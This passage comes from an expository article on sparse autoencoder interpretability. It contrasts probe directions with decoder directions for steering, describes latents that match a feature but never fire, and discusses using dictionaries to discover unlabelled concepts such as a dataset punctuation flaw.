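where c is 1 if a message is about phishing and 0 otherwise, and n measures something unrelated, such as the formality of the message. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c, so a probe with weights (1, −1) detects phishing perfectly. But the model represents phishing along (1, 0). If we add (1, −1) to the activations, c rises by 2 and n falls by 1, so the message also becomes less formal as far as the model is concerned. The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the model stores it. For this reason, researchers usually steer with a latent's decoder column rather than its encoder row.

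Even a latent with the right direction may play no role in a particular behaviour. Our phishing latent could fire on every phishing request while the model refuses those requests because of a more general feature for deception. Removing the phishing latent would then leave the refusals unchanged.

A good match on inputs can still be useful evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their latents steered nearly as well when selected only by their match with the tags, without checking their effect on the output. But successful steering shows that later layers respond to a push in the latent's direction, and that push may move the activations much further than ordinary text ever does. To find out whether the model relies on a feature, one has to remove it where it occurs naturally and see what changes.

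### Matching columns, silent latents

The decoder column can mislead in the opposite way, by matching a feature that the latent doesn't detect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a toy model with eight dimensions, which represented 22 of its 32 features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 latents on the model's activations and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder column was at least 0.90. Studies of artificial activations often use similar criteria.

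In a well-trained dictionary, all 22 features passed, but for two of them the matching latent never fired when the feature was present, so removing the latent had no effect. In a deliberately poor dictionary, this happened for 17 of the 22 features. Some of the latents that never fired had a nearly perfect similarity of 0.9998.

Bal traces the failures in the good dictionary to pairs of features that share one dimension in opposite directions. If one feature points along w and the other along −w, a latent with the column w matches both, because the comparison ignores the sign, but its encoder responds only to the first. A detector built on this latent would miss every case of the second feature, although subtracting the latent's column from the activations would still steer the model towards the second feature. In the poor dictionary, many latents stayed inactive because they were not among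 the few most strongly activated latents that a Top-K SAE keeps.

These failures come from a geometric measure, not from latents that fit their labels on real inputs. Checking the sign would reveal the opposite pairs, and checking when each latent fires would reveal both kinds of failure. A small test on GPT-2 found one silent match among seven, too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models. The result is still a good reason not to choose a detector by its decoder column alone.

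### Concepts that nobody thought to label

After the results on probing and steering, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. *Position* argues that these results concern only tasks in which the user must name the concept first, such as detecting phishing or steering a model towards baseball. Anyone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it, train a probe or write a prompt. A dictionary therefore competes with methods designed for that concept, and it starts at a disadvantage because its latents can't contain more information than the activations they come from.

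In other cases, the user doesn't know which concept matters. An editor may want to know what makes people click on a headline, or an auditor may want to know what biases a model's decisions. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, but nobody would have trained a probe for it without already knowing it was the answer. A dictionary provides thousands of candidates without requiring labelled concepts, and the user can search them for those that predict the outcome.

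*Position* cites two lines of work in support. One uses latents to find concepts that predict engagement with news headlines or partisanship in speeches to the US Congress. One latent from the speeches, for example, corresponds to criticism of Congress for failing to act. The other line of work examines what language models represent as they work, such as after they write the first line of a poem. In both cases, the research identified the concepts, so a ready-made probe could not have replaced the dictionary.

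*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* provides another example, despite its negative results. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic label described statistical data and measurements, but it fired mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to a flaw in the dataset involving final punctuation, which nobody had labelled as a concept: the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

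The researchers then showed that they could have found the flaw without a dictionary. They trained a logistic regression probe to separate the two groups, ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. So a probe can also reveal an unexpected concept when there are labels for the *outcome*. They grant that dictionaries have one theoretical advantage, because latents can separate several independent causes while a probe gives a single direction.

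Low recall matters much less for discovery than for detection. Suppose the phishing company compares accounts it has banned with ordinary ones and finds a latent that fires on 60 messages from the banned accounts and on almost none from the others. All 60 ask for fake delivery notices, a scam the company didn't know about. If there are 500 such requests in total, the latent's recall is only 0.12, but the company can now collect more examples and train a probe to find the rest.

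Wrong labels remain a problem, since someone who had relied on the label about statistics would have missed the punctuation. Accidental matches also remain a problem. If none of 16,000 latents were really connected to banned accounts, about 160 would still pass a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate, so the company should check its finding on new accounts. And if the dictionary has no latent for a rare scam, the search results won't show that one is missing.
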